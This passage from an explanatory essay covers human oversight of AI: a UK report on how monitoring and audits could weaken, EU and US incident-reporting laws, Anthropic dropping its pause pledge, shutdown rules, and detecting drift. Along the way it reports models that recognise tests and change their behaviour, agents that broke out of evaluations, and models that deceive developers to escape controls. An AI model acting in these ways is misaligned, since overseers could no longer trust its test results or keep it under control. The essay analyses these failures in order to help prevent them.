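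Single cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for proving them. Knight's failure shows that going back to old code is not always safe, and Challenger shows that a problem known to many engineers may still not get fixed. A detailed case can also contain comparisons. NASA stopped flights for other faults, including a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, so schedule pressure did not override every warning. Vaughan explains this by arguing that the duct was a clear threat, while the damage to the rings and the loose foam were ambiguous. Researchers can check this claim against other faults.

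After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an engineering centre to review recurring faults that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. Unlike an accident inquiry, such a review can include the many faults that really were harmless, so it can help show how often engineers were right to keep flying.

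## The power to intervene in interviews, laws and company commitments

Reviewing recurring faults makes flights safer only if somebody is able and willing to stop the flights. The people best placed to intervene in AI systems mostly work for the companies that build them. Laws and company policies partly determine what should prompt these people to act, what they must do, and how fast.

### What 25 experts expect

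The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has examined whether overseers will still be able to see what AI systems are doing as the technology develops. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published the results in *Loss of Oversight* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities, a literature review, and their own analysis. *Loss of Oversight* covers auditing models before release, monitoring them in training and use, and investigating incidents.

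They conclude that current methods depend on features that today's models have but may lose. Auditors need models to behave in tests as they do in real use, but models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which already threatens the validity of some audits. Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write in ordinary language before they answer. If that reasoning became less informative, overseers could still watch what models do, but this works best when a harmful action is obvious. Investigators need records complete enough to reconstruct an incident, which would be harder if models stored memories in a form people can't read or kept learning between uses. Newer methods, such as examining a model's internal workings or training it to be honest, are not yet mature enough to make up for these losses.

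Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. They rated how likely each was to reach a given severity before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning a chance of 55% to 75%. They argue that oversight will probably weaken even though each way is uncertain. If five of them were independent and each had a 55% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 98%. But several are driven by growing AI capability, so they aren't independent, and if all five happened together or not at all, the chance would be only 55%.

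Interviews can help identify what could go wrong, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it will. The experts were not a random sample, and the percentages are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. Taylor, the lead author, is also less pessimistic about the present than the title suggests. On the web forum LessWrong, Taylor described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

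Oversight itself can drift, and UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties it relies on. Taylor and colleagues want developers to state which properties their safety claims depend on, measure them regularly and forecast how long they will last. They also want developers to keep the most informative signals out of training, for much the same reason that Gilbert and colleagues kept oversight metrics out of the score.

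The experts disagreed about how quickly written reasoning might disappear. Some developers may switch to models that reason entirely in their internal state, which would remove one of the strongest signals overseers have. The experts also disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use, and how much to conclude from staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave.

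People also disagree about whether safeguards that block or reverse a model's suspicious actions during use are enough to prevent serious harm, which affects when people need to intervene. If these safeguards are enough, a company can release a model with some doubts about its aims and correct it later. If not, the company needs strong evidence about those aims before release, and the decision to release may be its last easy chance to stop.

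### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, which include software for hiring, education and policing. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

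These duties match epistemic access and causal power, two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not protect them much, since students shifted their standards even after Levari and colleagues warned them about it.

Article 14 is better suited to correcting a single bad decision than a slow decline. It lets an overseer override the system "in any particular situation", but doesn't require anyone to compare this year's decisions with last year's. If hiring software gradually began to reject more applicants who had taken time off to raise children, each rejection might look reasonable to the person reviewing it. The Act separately requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout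 its life after sale, which is more likely to reveal the pattern.

The EU has postponed much of this. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the oversight duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

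The chapter on monitoring after sale and reporting incidents has applied since 2 August 2026, because the EU did not postpone it. The EU did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear who has to monitor and report before December 2027.

### How soon companies must report

California's and New York's laws apply to developers of *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose ones, rather than to particular uses. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The next table lists the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and California's statute, which CounselStack reproduces.

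| Law | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
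| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor of New York had proposed California's 15 days and that legislators negotiated the shorter deadline. The legislators also obtained the "reasonable belief" trigger, which could matter more. Suppose a developer has good grounds to suspect an incident on 1 March but does not confirm it until six weeks later. If a 15-day deadline ran only from confirmation, the developer would have 57 days from 1 March to report the incident, compared with three days under New York's rule.

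The definitions exclude most slow drift, including a video feed that viewers increasingly regret watching. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury. California's statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The EU's definition is wider and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the hiring software might qualify once its pattern became unlawful discrimination.

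California and New York also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where developers can submit these summaries confidentially. Because the summaries are due even if no incident has occurred, they could reveal a gradual change before anyone is harmed. But the developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary, so the state will learn little about a change that the developer has missed.

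### Where the deadlines fit in response time

All the incident deadlines start after somebody has noticed the incident, so they leave out detection lag. If the video company had been required to report, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made its report 12 days earlier, while more frequent surveys would have made it 18 weeks earlier.

The usual deadlines are also too long to help with sudden failures. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, and OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within five days of releasing the sycophantic update. A report that arrives on day 15 can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but people have to act long before then to stop the damage.

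Article 73 requires the provider to do more than report an incident. It must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, but there is no deadline by which the correction must work. National authorities have seven days from notification to take appropriate measures, so they could lawfully act as late as 22 days after the provider became aware of the incident. New York's office must review developers' reports, but Section 1422 sets no deadline for the review. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office will begin publishing annual summaries, without names, in 2028.

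Under one European rule, a provider must inform the authorities during an investigation before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that overwrites a faulty model in an emergency repair may destroy the evidence. It can avoid this by storing the faulty version and its logs before restoring the old one, which would also give it material for the retrospective audits that EleutherAI recommends.

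### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can commit to act sooner than the law requires. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

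GovAI describes Anthropic's main reason as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Firstpost reports that the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

A made-up example shows this argument's strength and limits. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6% a year, and if one of them pauses, it falls to 7.8%. If the company that pauses is the most careful one, with a risk of only 0.5%, the total falls from 8.2% to 7.8%. A careful company could reasonably doubt that such a small reduction is worth losing its influence over the field. But the calculation assumes that nobody else reacts. A pause that persuaded two rivals to stop would reduce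 the risk much more, and a company that keeps racing may push its rivals to take greater risks.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now see little value in any AI company's safety promises. Regulators and rivals can't base their plans on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome.

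Anthropic's revision does well on the entitlement and knowledge tests for legitimacy, because the policy was voluntary and the company published the new text alongside the old versions. It has more difficulty with independence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had himself tied to the mast to resist a pressure he foresaw, and competition was the most foreseeable pressure on a promise to pause. A defender could reply that the commitment made sense only while there was some hope that other companies would bind themselves too.

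Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. This gives managers more room for judgement than the old thresholds did, which helps if those thresholds were badly placed. It also makes response time depend more on the deciding stage, because somebody has to judge that a risk report warrants action. It will be harder for outsiders to check whether managers gave a worrying report the weight it deserved than it would have been to check whether Anthropic had paused at a threshold.

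Anthropic published three further versions by 26 May, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Comparing the latest version with the one from 2023 would also help readers judge how far the policy has moved.

### Shutdown rules and unreleased models

Microsoft has focused on how a model should respond when people intervene. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Unlike the off-switch game, it does not make shutdown depend on the model's own doubts.

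Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. So there is no evidence yet that training on the code makes models accept shutdown when it conflicts with a task. Even a perfectly obedient model would speed up only the acting stage, because somebody would still have to notice a problem and decide that it is worth stopping for.

That decision is under dispute at two leading companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that are far more capable than the public ones and have been difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, though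 some insiders think the problem can be fixed.

Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The sources are anonymous and may not be typical of their colleagues, but they have seen more than outsiders can. By their account, many people at both companies have recognised a problem but have not agreed on what to do about it.

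Keeping a model internal protects the public from direct contact with it, but the company also loses the people who are best at noticing faults. Users' complaints helped reveal the goblins, the sycophancy and the faults in Claude. Far fewer people see a model's work inside a company, and if they use it to build the next model, its faults may spread before anyone outside encounters them. The three-monthly summaries would then be one of the authorities' few regular sources of information.

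It can also be hard to find out who has the authority to stop a model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis that found nobody publicly named as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. One named role could approve temporary use before an audit was complete, but the public record named nobody who could withdraw that approval. Somebody may hold this power privately, but staff would lose time in an emergency if they had to find out who it was.

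*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes release decisions, escalation and override controls among what a company's own auditors could check. An auditor could separately ask three employees who is allowed to withdraw a model on a Sunday night, then phone that person at that time.

### What each kind of intervention costs

Companies have several ways to intervene, and most of them become more expensive as people come to rely on a system.

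| Intervention | What it helps against | Cost early on | Cost once people depend on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Faults that appear among the first users | A slower launch | Much the same, though urgent improvements also have to wait |
| Rollback | Changes in the system itself | A few days' improvements | Months of improvements, and customers' software that needs the new version |
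| Limits on use | Harm from particular tasks, tools or users | Some useful work | Services that customers have built around those uses |
| Switching off | Further harm from that system | Little, if people can still do the work | Work stops, or people without recent practice take over |
| Halting training | Problems in the next model | Idle staff and computers | A longer wait for improvements that customers expect, and ground lost to rivals |

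Staged release works best against faults that can be recognised quickly. Suppose a company with 10 million users gives a new version to 1% of them in the first week, 10% in the second and everyone after that. A fault recognised after ten days reaches 1 million people instead of 10 million, but one recognised after ten weeks reaches everyone for eight weeks. The company could guard against slower faults by leaving a small random group on the old version for a year and comparing them with other users every month. That group would miss a year of improvements, and engineers would have to maintain two versions.

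Limits on use can work even when nobody has noticed a fault, provided that software enforces them. But once the limits restrict what customers want to do, the company will face pressure to loosen them. If it allows an agent to spend $500 a day, some customers will ask for $1,000, and each increase will seem small. Halting training keeps a fault from reaching the next model, but it doesn't change the models people already use.

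Growing dependence also makes overseers slower to act, even if they are completely rational. They should stop a system if

chance that the drift is real × harm it would do > cost of stopping

Suppose the drift would do $100 million of harm. Stopping the system in its first month costs $5 million, so a 5% chance of real drift is enough to justify stopping it. Two years later, other businesses rely on the system and stopping it costs $60 million, so the overseers need to be 60% sure.

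Overseers need more time to become more certain that a process is drifting. If they initially thought drift was 1% likely, their evidence would have to favour drift by about 5 to 1 to make them 5% sure, and by about 149 to 1 to make them 60% sure. Suppose they take weekly readings, which the drift has shifted by half a standard deviation. By the information formula for control charts, each reading adds 0.125 on average to the natural logarithm of those odds. The overseers would then need about 13 weeks to become 5% sure and 40 weeks to become 60% sure. If the drift could be corrected only within the first 36 weeks, overseers who waited until they were 60% sure would act too late.

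The harm can grow with dependence too, and if it grew as fast as the cost of stopping, the overseers would need no more certainty than before. If it grows more slowly, they can prepare in advance to make stopping cheaper. For example, a company could keep a contract with a second supplier or have staff do the work by hand one day a month. If this cut the cost of stopping from $60 million to $20 million, the overseers would need to be only 20% sure, and reaching that level of certainty would take about 26 weeks.

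This kind of preparation is easy to neglect while a system works well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that, with AI, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described now takes only months. That loss also makes it more expensive to switch the system off. There is little published evidence on the cost of withdrawing an AI system that people depend on, so a company that rehearses a withdrawal will probably learn more from its own figures than from anyone else's.

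Stopping a drifting optimisation process may eventually become impossible, or require more sacrifice than people will accept. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a framework for managing catastrophic loss of control, separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". People can still contain the first kind, and for accidents Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, which work like trading halts on stock exchanges. Only preparations made beforehand can help with the second kind. The window for correction closes before either point, because it lasts only while people will accept the sacrifices that correction requires.

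Like circuit breakers, officials who would respond to an emergency need a threshold for acting. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, officials would have to argue about whether an event counted as an emergency while it was happening.

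### Containment has outpaced detection

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, and AI companies quickly tightened their restrictions. That December, Verma (2026) wrote *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Verma argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that they can't contain or control what they can't see.

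Some containment, however, works without detection. An agent with no connection to a bank can't empty an account there, even if nobody is watching. But engineers can close only the routes they have thought of, and they need some way to detect an agent that has found another. RAND adds that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

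Containment is even weaker against slow drift, because a drifting system may do harm without ever breaking out. The video site's ranking software could run on a locked computer with no internet access and still fill the feed with clips that waste people's time. The harm comes from the list of clips the company built it to produce. A monthly survey might change that list, but tighter restrictions on the computer would not.

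The institute's researchers also expect serious failures to begin gradually. The institute's paper *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* compares losing control of AI to Hemingway's description of bankruptcy, which came "Gradually, and then suddenly." If that is right, people have the most time to act while the signs are still weak. Another of its papers, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which agree beforehand on the signs of a coming attack and then watch for them. The method works less well for failures that nobody has imagined, and it has no track record with AI.

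A company can measure detection and containment separately in a single drill. A few employees plant a harmless fault in an isolated copy of a system without telling the team that monitors it. They record how long the team takes to notice the fault, and then how long it takes to shut the copy down. If noticing takes three weeks and the shutdown takes ten minutes, a faster stop button would barely reduce the total response time.
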